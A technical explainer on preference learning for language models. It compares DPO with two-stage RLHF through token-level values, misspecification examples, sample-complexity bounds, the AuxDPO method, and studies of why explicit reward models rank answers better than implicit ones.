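A reward model scores finished answers, whereas a policy must use the same information to choose each token in turn. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) worked out what the policy must encode at each step.

Write $y_{\le t}$ for the first $t$ tokens of an answer. The probability that an answer from the optimal policy begins with these tokens is the sum of $\pi^*$ over every way of finishing it:

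$$\pi^*(y_{\le t}|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}|x)}{Z(x)}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

The average is over the ways in which the reference policy would finish the answer. The *token-level value* is $\beta$ times the logarithm of that average:

$$q(y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

Dividing the probability of the first $t$ tokens by the probability of the first $t-1$ gives the optimal probability of token $t$, and $Z(x)$ cancels:

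$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}=q(y_{\le t})-q(y_{\le t-1})$$

After the last token there is nothing left to average, so $q$ equals the reward. Every earlier value follows from the values one token later:

$$q(y_{\le t-1})=\beta\log\sum_{s}\pi_{\text{ref}}(s|x,y_{<t})\,\exp\big(q(y_{<t},s)/\beta\big)$$

Before the first token, $q$ is $\beta\log Z(x)$. If we add up the log-ratios over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel and leave $r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$, which is DPO's implicit reward.

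Suppose a model first writes either "Think" or "Guess", then a right or wrong answer. The reward is 2 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the first token, and $\beta=1$. The reference policy picks "Think" and "Guess" equally often. It is right 90% of the time after "Think" and 10% of the time after "Guess".

| Token | Reference probability | Token-level value | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
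|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 0.5 | 1.910 | 0.805 | 0.476 |
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.195 | −0.940 |
| Right, after Think | 0.9 | 2 | 0.985 | 0.090 |
| Wrong, after Think | 0.1 | 0 | 0.015 | −1.910 |
| Right, after Guess | 0.1 | 2 | 0.451 | 1.506 |
| Wrong, after Guess | 0.9 | 0 | 0.549 | −0.494 |

The value of "Think" is $\log(0.9e^2+0.1)\approx1.910$. For each of the two right answers, the log-ratios add up to 0.566, which is the reward of 2 minus $\log Z\approx1.434$.

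A reward model for this task only has to recognise right answers. The policy must also learn that "Think" is a better opening than "Guess", which depends on what the reference policy tends to write after each. If the reference policy were right half the time after either opening, both openings would have a value of 1.434 and the policy should not change the first token's probabilities, even though the reward would be unchanged. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, conclude that a policy has a harder function to fit than a reward model, because the policy's target combines the reward with the reference policy.

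In two-stage RLHF the policy must fit this harder function too. But it learns from the reward model's scores on as many new answers as the developer has the compute to generate, whereas DPO has to learn the function from the labelled comparisons.

Rafailov and colleagues define the value slightly differently, adding $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the current token. This gives what reinforcement learning calls the soft Q-function. A language model's raw token scores, multiplied by $\beta$, equal this function up to a constant at each step. As with the implicit reward, this is true of any language model for some reward.

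The log-ratios are one way of dividing an answer's reward among its tokens. Potential shaping can shift reward between tokens without changing any comparison of complete answers, so we can't tell from such comparisons which division is correct. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any per-token reward up to this kind of shift. To see how a trained model divides the reward, they changed the salary and the seniority of the job in a correct summary of a post about a job offer. The altered tokens stood out in the log-ratios of a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters, although its training labels only compared whole summaries. The researchers describe this as an early qualitative sign and call for larger tests.

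They also used the values to explain beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step and looks for the most probable complete one. Under the optimal policy, the most probable answer is the one with the highest sum of reward and $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Searching with five candidates improved the DPO model's win rates by 10–15%. With more candidates, the summaries grew very long and win rates fell, much as they do when reinforcement learning over-optimizes a learned reward.

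### Weak reward models and weak policies

Shi and colleagues compare the methods by the KL-penalised objective, computed with the true reward. They first assume unlimited comparisons between answers drawn from the reference policy, and perfect optimisation, so that only the limits of the networks matter:

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class is misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Both methods are optimal | DPO is at least as good |
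| Policy class is misspecified | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

If the reward model learns the true reward, perfect reinforcement learning finds the best policy that the policy network can represent. DPO chooses from the same policies, so it can't do better. If the policy network can represent the optimal policy, DPO finds it, because no other policy fits the comparisons as well.

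Showing that one method can be strictly better requires examples. In one example, a policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and gives answers A, B and C probabilities proportional to $(e^\theta,\ e^{-\theta},\ 1)$. The reference policy has $\theta=0$, so each answer has probability one third. Raising A's probability relative to C's always lowers B's probability relative to C's by the same factor.

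Suppose A and B have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and $\beta=0.1$. The optimal policy would make C less likely and raise the probabilities of A and B equally, which this policy can't do. Comparisons of A with C push $\theta$ up, comparisons of B with C push it down just as strongly, and A and B tie. DPO therefore stays at $\theta=0$ for any $\beta$ and any size of reward, and keeps answering C a third of the time. Reinforcement learning instead looks for the policy that scores best overall, so it can choose one that almost always answers A and almost never answers C. That policy's objective is about 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO's.

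The result reverses when the reward model has these limits and the policy can be any distribution. The best reward model of this form gives all three answers the same score, so reinforcement learning leaves the policy unchanged, while DPO finds the true optimum.

Online DPO doesn't always close the gap when only the policy is limited. In another version of the first example, A and B have a reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, $\beta=1$ and $\theta$ must stay between −2 and 2. Shi and colleagues chose the pairs with a sampling scheme designed to make online DPO follow the true objective, but the policy still returned to $\theta=0$, where the objective is 8, rather than moving to $\theta=2$, where it is 9.9.

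When both networks are misspecified, the result depends on how their limitations compare. If the reward model can represent the same rewards as the policy's log-ratios, both methods fit the same reward and end at the same policy. Online DPO can then do better than both. Suppose the rewards for A, B and C are 24, 12 and 0, and the reward model and policy both have the form above. Offline DPO stops near $\theta=0.76$, because raising A further would put B even further below C, and the data contain many pairs in which people prefer B. As online DPO raises $\theta$, the policy seldom answers B, so those pairs become rare and $\theta$ climbs to its limit of 2. The objective rises from 15.6 to 20.3. This helps because, as Shi and colleagues show, improving a policy's true objective amounts to reducing the errors in its reward gaps between answers that it gives.

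Even if one network can represent everything the other can and more, either method can produce the better policy. Extra flexibility can even do harm. In one of the paper's examples, a more flexible reward model makes the two-stage policy worse than DPO's, though the difference is negligible, about 0.000005 on an objective of 0.89.

 

A proof that such a case exists rules out any general ranking of the two methods, but it doesn't show that the difference is large enough to matter.

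Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters). They treated the scores from an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They then compared reinforcement learning with online DPO, using three random seeds. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and its output layer.

Reinforcement learning did better with the true reward and a weak policy, while online DPO did better with a weak reward model and a fully trained policy. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. When neither was weak, reinforcement learning pulled ahead as they scaled up the reward from 0.4 to 4. The two methods have the same optimum in that case, but online DPO's loss follows the true objective less closely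 when reward gaps are large.

These results match the table, but the researchers created the weaknesses themselves. The experiments show that a large enough weakness in one network determines which method does better, but they don't show how weak ordinary networks are.

### Learning a simple reward from few comparisons

Even if both networks can represent the right function, one may need more data to find it. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task in which the model writes two tokens, each described by $d$ numerical features. The reward is called *sparse* because it depends on only $k$ features of the first token and one feature of the second.

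The proof uses the token-level value. A reward model needs only $k$ nonzero weights for the first token. The policy's weights must also account for which second token the reference policy is likely to write. Shi and colleagues build the task so that these probabilities depend on all $d$ features of the first token, which means the policy must learn a dense set of weights even though the reward is sparse.

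With $n$ comparisons, the mean squared error in the reward gaps is at most of order

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for the reward model, and at least of order }\ \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, $k\log d$ is about 69, so DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. If 5% of 4,096 features mattered, DPO's error would be only about 2.4 times as large.

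The reward model also has this advantage only with an unusual fitting method, which must find the best set of $k$ features. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. A faster method, which penalises large weights, has an error bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO holds only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and at that size the faster method's bound is worse than $d/n$. Developers normally use neither method to fit reward models. In this task, a developer could also calculate the dense part from the reference policy and subtract it, but for real text that would require a sum over every possible continuation.

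The experiments give more direct support. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, once as a reward model and once with DPO. They did this with labels for which answer was better and, separately, for which was safer. In both cases, the reward model gained an advantage over DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank. This fits the theory, although the experiment doesn't show that sparsity was the reason.

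An earlier analysis had reached a more even verdict. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of $d_R$ features and policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of $d_P$ features, up to a constant for each prompt. They judged policies by reward alone, without the KL penalty. Both methods then lose something because the penalty holds them back. When both classes are realisable, the further loss from limited data is of order

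$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for two-stage RLHF, and }\ \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

With 100 features each and $\beta=0.1$, both terms are 0.1 at 10,000 comparisons. At a million, they are 0.01 for two-stage RLHF and 0.001 for DPO, again ignoring constants. But if $\beta$ is fixed, the loss from the penalty does not shrink as data accumulate. If the developer instead lowers $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, DPO's term becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the method with fewer features to learn has the advantage. Shi and colleagues find a gap between the methods even when both have the same number of features.

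Nika and colleagues also considered the case where the reward model can't represent the true reward. Two-stage RLHF then has an extra error that more data can't remove, while DPO has an extra term that a developer can control by adjusting $\beta$. Adjusting $\beta$ doesn't always help, though. In the example where A and B tie, DPO stays at the reference policy for every $\beta$.

### A policy that moves the wrong way

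Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) object in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that this example is a special case because A and B are tied, and that in it DPO only fails to improve the policy. They use the same one-number policy to show that DPO can also make a policy worse.

Let the rewards of A, B and C be 2, 3 and 1, with $\beta=10$. The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, for an expected reward of 2. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C. DPO's implicit reward for A is $10\theta$ higher than for C, and the true gap is 1, so DPO sets $\theta$ near 0.1. This correctly makes A more likely than C, but it also makes B, the best answer, the least likely of the three, and expected reward falls to about 1.97.

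The best policy under the KL penalty has $\theta$ near −0.05 and an expected reward of about 2.02. Two-stage RLHF finds it if the reward model can represent the true reward. With unlimited data, even a small share of comparisons involving B is enough to learn B's reward exactly.

DPO's result depends on which pairs people compare:

| Most comparisons are between | θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Penalised objective |
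|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.10 | 0.367, 0.301, 0.332 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| A and B | −0.05 | 0.317, 0.350, 0.333 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| B and C | −0.20 | 0.269, 0.402, 0.329 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| All pairs equally | −0.04 | 0.319, 0.348, 0.333 | 2.01 | 2.01 |

When most comparisons are between B and C, the policy moves in the right direction but too far, and the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

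Gopalan and colleagues explain this geometrically, treating the three rewards as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. The implicit rewards that this policy can produce lie approximately on a line in the direction $(1,-1,0)$. DPO picks the point on the line closest to the true reward, meaning the one where the policy's predicted choice probabilities differ least from the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. Changing these weights moves the closest point unless the true reward is itself on the line, up to a constant.

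The reference policy gives every answer a probability of one third, so poor coverage doesn't cause the reversal. Unlimited data and perfect optimisation wouldn't prevent it, but it does require a skewed dataset. If people compared pairs drawn from this reference policy, every pair would come up equally often and DPO would get close to the optimum. The example also gives two-stage RLHF a reward model without the policy's limits, but one restricted to the same line would make the same mistake.

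### AuxDPO

The repair that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the dataset an adjustable offset $\delta$ to its implicit reward. The loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\delta_w-\delta_l\big)$$

Unrestricted offsets could fit every label by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not change the best policy if added to the reward. For small policy changes, this means that $\delta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, evaluated at the reference policy, must average to zero over that policy's answers.

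In the three-answer example, the condition requires A and B to have the same offset. The offsets can then correct any mismatch involving C, but they cannot change the gap between A and B. That gap is $20\theta$ under the policy and its true value is −1, so $\theta=-0.05$, regardless of which pairs people compared most.

In a simulation with 50 comparisons of A with C and five of each other pair, DPO lowered expected reward from 2 to about 1.90, while AuxDPO raised it to 2.20. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO reached 2.17 and AuxDPO again reached 2.20. The values of $\theta$ in this simulation are for $\beta=1$, where the exact optimum is near $\theta=-1$ and has an expected reward of 2.42. AuxDPO moved $\theta$ in the right direction but stopped at −0.5, about half as far as it should have gone, because its condition on the offsets is accurate only when $\beta$ is large and the policy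 hardly changes.

Gopalan and colleagues also trained language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. They trained one set of models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and the other on part of MMLU-Pro itself. DPOP is the variant of DPO from Pal and colleagues that keeps chosen answers likely.

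| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also beat DPO with all three models at ranking a chosen answer above a rejected one, though IPO did slightly better in one of those tests. But AuxDPO used about 82 gigabytes of memory on most of the graphics processors that trained the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 29 for DPO.

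It is less clear that the theory explains the improvement. A model with 8 billion weights has far more weights than a batch has answers, so the gradients for different answers are usually independent, and only offsets of zero then meet the condition exactly. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty and add a floor that stops the offsets from shrinking to zero. The trained offsets may therefore break the condition that justifies them. The experiments with language models also compare AuxDPO only with other direct methods, so they don't show whether it gets closer to the policy that two-stage RLHF would find.

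### From small examples to large models

In the three-answer examples, one number controls the whole policy. But a large network can usually fit every label in its training set, so the main problem is that many policies fit equally well. Shi and colleagues argue that limited data have a similar effect to a limited network, because a model fitted to few comparisons also differs somewhat from the right function.

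Misspecification should matter more when developers train only a small part of a network, as they often do to save memory. Gopalan and colleagues trained from 25% to 100% of a network's layers, and also tried training only the last layer or a small add-on to it. Accuracy generally rose with the number of trainable weights, but little beyond 75% of layers. AuxDPO had a clear advantage over DPO in the most restricted settings, as the theory predicts. But it also led when they trained every weight, where the theory gives less reason to expect a difference.

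Developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, as OpenAI did for the largest InstructGPT. A small reward model is more likely to be misspecified, which favours DPO, but the policy has the harder function to learn, which favours two-stage RLHF. The theory doesn't establish which effect is larger, so the sizes of the two networks don't settle which method should do better.

Shi and colleagues cite several larger studies to support their predictions, but those studies allow other explanations. They attribute PPO's lead over DPO in experiments by Ivison and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues to good reward signals, but PPO also had the advantage of training on fresh answers. They suggest that DPO beat PPO on film reviews in the original DPO paper because PPO's reward model was weak, but DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward.

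Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison of online DPO with GRPO on maths problems is a better test, because both methods had a reliable reward and fresh answers. If the policy network's limits had seriously hurt online DPO, GRPO should have done better, but the two performed about equally well.

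## Why a separate reward model often ranks answers better

Training a policy on fresh answers requires a way to score them. A DPO policy could score them itself with its implicit reward, but developers usually fit a separate reward model. The separate model tends to rank answers more accurately, though the reason isn't obvious.

Explicit and implicit reward models are nearly identical. Both can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss. To score an answer, an explicit reward model multiplies the network's hidden embedding at the end of the answer by one list of weights, while an implicit one uses the network's token probabilities. The explicit model also adds no information about people beyond what the comparisons contain, because processing data can never add information about its source (the data-processing inequality).

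### Measurements of the gap

Early evidence comes from *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), which trained explicit and implicit rewards on one preference dataset at a time, using models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. It then tested each reward on new pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others. On the same dataset, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, which is about even. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. Its average lead was 3% and its largest was 7%. The explicit reward also did better when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the model that wrote the answers changed.

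This difference carried over to training. Lin and colleagues started with a 2-billion-parameter model that had reached a 10.1% win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO, then ran two rounds of iterative DPO. The win rate rose to 13.9% when an explicit reward model was used to rank the answers, but only to 11.1% when the policy's own implicit reward was used.

The top of the leaderboard for RewardBench, a reward model benchmark from the same year, also suggested that explicit reward models generalise better, according to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025). This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because models on a leaderboard usually differ in their training data too.

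*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark, still finds a gap. For each of 1,097 tasks, Zhou and Li collected four answers in contrasting styles and wrote prompts that each called for one of them. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. An explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 family, with 8 billion parameters, scored the right answer higher in 62.7% of pairs. The implicit reward of the DPO model from the same family did so in 55.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The two models' training data may differ, so the type of reward may not explain the whole gap. The test is also hard for explicit models, and the best of the 24 scorers they tested was right only 70% of the time.

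### When the two routes must agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage RLHF and direct training should give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions. In the simplest version, there is no reference policy, $\beta=1$, and the policy gets a bonus for randomness. Direct training treats $\log\pi$ as the reward for each policy $\pi$ and finds the policy $\hat\pi$ that fits the comparisons best. If reward models can represent exactly the same rewards as policies, then the best reward model is $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$. Every policy is optimal for the reward it defines, so reinforcement learning on $\hat r$ also gives $\hat\pi$.

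Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for unlimited data, but the newer theorem holds for any dataset, however small or patchy. Like the theorem in the DPO paper, it doesn't determine which policy each route finds when many fit equally well. The version with a reference policy also assumes that the network can represent the best-fitting policy out of all possible policies.

### A gap on Reddit summaries

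Swamy and colleagues then ran an experiment that matched the theorem's conditions as closely as they could. They used Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and the human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same comparisons. The reward model differed only in its last layer, which produced a single score.

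The offline and online versions both trained the policy with DPO, using the same settings and number of training steps, so that the optimiser couldn't cause a difference. The offline version trained it on the human comparisons. In the online version, the starting policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the top and bottom summaries. The starting policy generated all the summaries in one batch before training, so this "online" DPO resembles a single round of iterative DPO.

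With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the training data. An online round also improved a policy that had already finished DPO training, without any new human labels, and did better than a second pass of offline DPO over the original comparisons. The policy's score on the training objective rose too, so the improvement was not just a quirk of GPT-4o.

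### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues dispute the obvious explanation, that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. They argue that the reward model's labels for those samples add no information about people's preferences, and that someone with the reward model could in principle compute the optimal policy without sampling. That computation isn't feasible for real text, so sampling may still be the only practical way to use what the reward model has learned.

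Another possibility is that DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference. Song and colleagues' HyPO, which adds an explicit KL penalty to DPO, closed only part of the gap with PPO. The experiment on summaries also constrained the policy in the same way in both versions.

A third possible explanation is that online training is an easier optimisation problem. The optimiser was the same, but redundant examples can still make a solution easier to find, just as filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier even when the original squares already determine the answer. To test this, the team nearly tripled the number of posts in online training, but the win rate hardly changed. This is evidence against the explanation, though the original posts may already have provided enough redundancy.

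Reward models might instead make better use of varied data, since the human comparisons covered summaries from many different models. A test of this explanation used a narrower dataset, with only the fine-tuned policy's summaries and labels from GPT-4o. With this data, an online round still improved the DPO policy.

The remaining explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared three scorers: an explicit reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and a version of the implicit reward with no reference policy. The explicit model fit held-out human comparisons best, and DPO's implicit reward fit them worst. The three scorers ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many new summaries. So explicit models do generalise better, but they are also ahead on data like their training data, which better generalisation to unfamiliar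 answers does not explain.

### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that a reward model has a simpler function to learn than a policy does. Many problems have a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that a solution is easier to check than to produce. You can check a route through a maze by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one you need to know which way to turn at every junction. A policy's token probabilities encode the token-level value, which is the harder function to learn, even if a developer uses them only to score finished answers. Shi and colleagues proved a version of this claim for a task with a sparse reward.

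On this account, a reward model fitted to limited data tends to be simple, and reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that is optimal for that reward. Two-stage RLHF searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the networks can represent the solutions, direct training restricted to the smaller set would find the same policy as RLHF. The only way they know to impose that restriction is to fit a reward model first.

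One objection is that if the same network serves as both reward model and policy, it can represent as many policies as rewards, so by the usual counting arguments neither should need more data than the other. Swamy and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, even when they could represent complicated ones. They cite several lines of research in support but do not measure how complex the reward or the policy is in their own models.

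The evidence that summaries are easy to judge is indirect. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best summary as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better. This would happen if summaries were easy to judge, but it would also happen if there were too few comparisons for a larger reward model to benefit from its size.

The hypothesis also predicts that online training should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created that situation in two ways:

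- They asked for two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. With so few tokens to choose, writing a good summary needs little planning. An online round improved the DPO policy's win rate by about 1% at most.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears, in order, in a new one. A perfect judge would have to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can simply write it down. An online round brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not yet reached its limit.

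The two-word result is stronger evidence than the ROUGE-L result. A reward model has no access to the reference summary for a new post, so it may have learned ROUGE-L badly. Online training would then fail regardless of what normally causes the gap. The two-word test also has a weakness, because two-word summaries can't differ as much in quality.

The hypothesis implies that the gap should disappear with unlimited data, because the comparisons would determine the right policy directly. Instead, the gap held steady at 10 to 12 points. Swamy and colleagues conclude that the dataset is far too small for the effect to appear. That is possible, but it means that this experiment doesn't test the prediction.

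### Judging without being able to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested whether an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but finding one is believed to be much harder in general.

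The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each paired with one correct route and one incorrect route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, and an explicit reward model did so 98.0% of the time. But the model behind the implicit reward produced no correct routes when it had one attempt per network to write its own, even for networks it had trained on.

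An implicit reward can rank answers correctly even when the model rarely writes a correct one, because it measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, not how high that probability is. Suppose correct answers have a combined probability of one in a billion under the reference policy. If training multiplies the probability of each by 2.7 and hardly changes the probabilities of incorrect answers, every correct answer gets an implicit reward of about $\beta$ and ranks above every incorrect one. The model still writes a correct answer less than three times in a billion. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

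An implicit reward can rank answers correctly even if the model can't write correct ones, but this generally holds only for small margins. If the reward scores every correct answer above every incorrect one by at least $\delta$, the model's odds of writing a correct answer must rise by a factor of at least $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With $\beta=0.01$, as in this experiment, a margin of 0.01 requires a factor of only 2.7, but a margin of 0.2 requires a factor of about 485 million. After an increase that large, the model could write correct routes too, unless they were extraordinarily rare to begin with.

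### Reliance on particular words

Razin and colleagues think implicit rewards are less accurate because they depend too much on the exact tokens in an answer. They calculated how a training step on one comparison changes the score of a different answer. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed training doesn't change the network's hidden embeddings.

When an explicit reward model is training on a preference pair, another answer's score rises if its hidden embedding is more similar to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's. The answer's wording affects this only through the embedding. Since hidden embeddings tend to reflect meaning, the score of a paraphrase of the chosen answer should rise too.

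For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the other answer and one from the training comparison. Each term is the similarity between the hidden embeddings of the text before each token, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. When the training token comes from the chosen answer, the coefficient is positive if the two tokens match. If they differ, it can be negative, especially when each token would have been likely in the other's place. The signs are reversed when the training token comes from the rejected answer.

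For example, suppose a model writes "yes" with probability 0.5, "certainly" with probability 0.4 and "no" with probability 0.1 in two similar contexts. If the chosen answer contains "yes", the coefficient is 0.42 for another "yes" but −0.48 for "certainly". Training the model to prefer "yes" can therefore lower the score of an answer that means the same thing.

The problem is most severe with one-token answers. If the hidden embeddings are fixed, training on "yes" over "no" changes only the weights that belong to those two tokens. Any two tokens that never appeared in training keep equal implicit rewards, so the implicit reward can't rank them. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if answers with similar meanings have similar hidden embeddings.

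The researchers tested this with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers agreed, in phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, in phrases such as "My judgement: no". After training, both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly. The researchers then reworded the answers, for example to "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. These figures are averages over four small language models, which the researchers trained in full, without the simplifying assumption.

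An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, perhaps partly because of the choice of words. Some rejected training answers begin with "My", and so do the reworded answers that agree. A scorer that had learned to penalise "My" would therefore rank the reworded pairs backwards. That would clearly show reliance on tokens, but ordinary paraphrases rarely share wording with rejected answers in this way.

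The effect is smaller on real preference data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, first on 2,000 comparisons of general chat answers and then separately on 1,000 comparisons of maths answers. The table gives the average accuracy of each kind of reward:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
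| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | The same pairs, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | Maths (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Maths (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Maths | New maths pairs (RewardMATH) | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths (RewardBench) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
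| Maths | Chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Maths | Code (RewardBench) | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit reward did better when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. Razin and colleagues consider new chat pairs a mild case of this, since they cover content similar to the training pairs in different words. Lin and colleagues, however, found almost no difference on new pairs from the training dataset, so the size of the advantage depends on the setup.

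On new subjects, the implicit reward often did as well as the explicit one or better. It was ahead on code in both experiments, and after chat training it was ahead by 22 points on one of the two maths tests. Reliance on tokens explains why an implicit reward might do worse, but not why it would do better, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. Especially oddly, on the RewardBench maths test, the implicit reward was right 73.7% of the time after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on maths.

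They also ruled out two simpler causes. An explicit reward model uses only the embedding at the end of the answer, whereas an implicit reward depends on the embeddings throughout it. But averaging the embeddings over the whole answer didn't remove the explicit model's advantage, and removing the reference policy from the implicit reward didn't either.

Besides being more accurate, the explicit models separated the answers in each pair by a larger margin. On new chat pairs, the average gap was 1.01 standard deviations of the model's scores, compared with 0.81 for the implicit rewards. A larger gap helps reinforcement learning, which makes slow progress when most answers get nearly the same score.

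### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts mostly address different questions. Swamy and colleagues try to explain why two-stage training produces a better policy, while Razin and colleagues try to explain why an explicit reward model scores answers more accurately. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation–verification gap may explain the difference between policies.

Swamy and colleagues also argue from their hypothesis that explicit reward models fit held-out comparisons better because a policy is harder to learn. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment is good evidence against this as a general rule, because the implicit reward was accurate even though writing correct routes was very hard. But it is one artificial task with clear right and wrong answers, so the difficulty of writing good answers may still reduce the implicit reward's accuracy on tasks like summarising.

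Razin and colleagues suggest that reliance on tokens could also explain some of the difference between policies. A DPO policy is the same network as its implicit reward, so if it learns to prefer certain words rather than a certain meaning, its answers will be worse. This could also account for the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L rewards exact words, and a method that relies on words should be at less of a disadvantage there.

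Researchers could separate the two explanations of accuracy by varying the difficulty of writing and the change in wording independently. They could train both kinds of reward on two-word and full-length summaries, then test each on summaries with familiar and unfamiliar wording. If reliance on tokens is the cause, the explicit model should be more accurate whenever the wording is unfamiliar, even on two-word summaries. If the difficulty of writing is the cause, the explicit model should be more accurate on full-length summaries, even when the wording is familiar, but not on two-word ones.

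A further experiment could test whether explicit judges produce better policies because they are more accurate. Researchers would run the same online training twice, once with an explicit judge and once with an implicit judge that ranks the policy's answers equally well. If the two policies turned out equally good, accuracy would be enough to explain the usual gap. If the explicit judge still produced a better policy, that would support the idea that a simple reward makes the search easier. Lin and colleagues swapped judges, but their judges were not equally accurate.

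### Implicit rewards as step-by-step scorers

Implicit rewards have a practical advantage in long chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning on maths problems often rewards only the final answer, which doesn't show which step went wrong. A *process reward model* scores each step, but training one normally requires expensive labels for every step. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so adding up the terms for the tokens in a step gives a score for that step without step labels.

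Yuan and colleagues used this in 2024 to train a step-by-step scorer without any step labels. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, describe the method. It needs only solutions marked right or wrong, and it trains a model $\pi_\phi$ so that

$$\sigma\bigg(\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}\bigg)$$

predicts the probability that a solution is right. The terms for the tokens in a step then serve as that step's score. Because this requires only a check of the final answer, a developer can keep updating the scorer while the policy trains, as a 2025 method called PRIME does.

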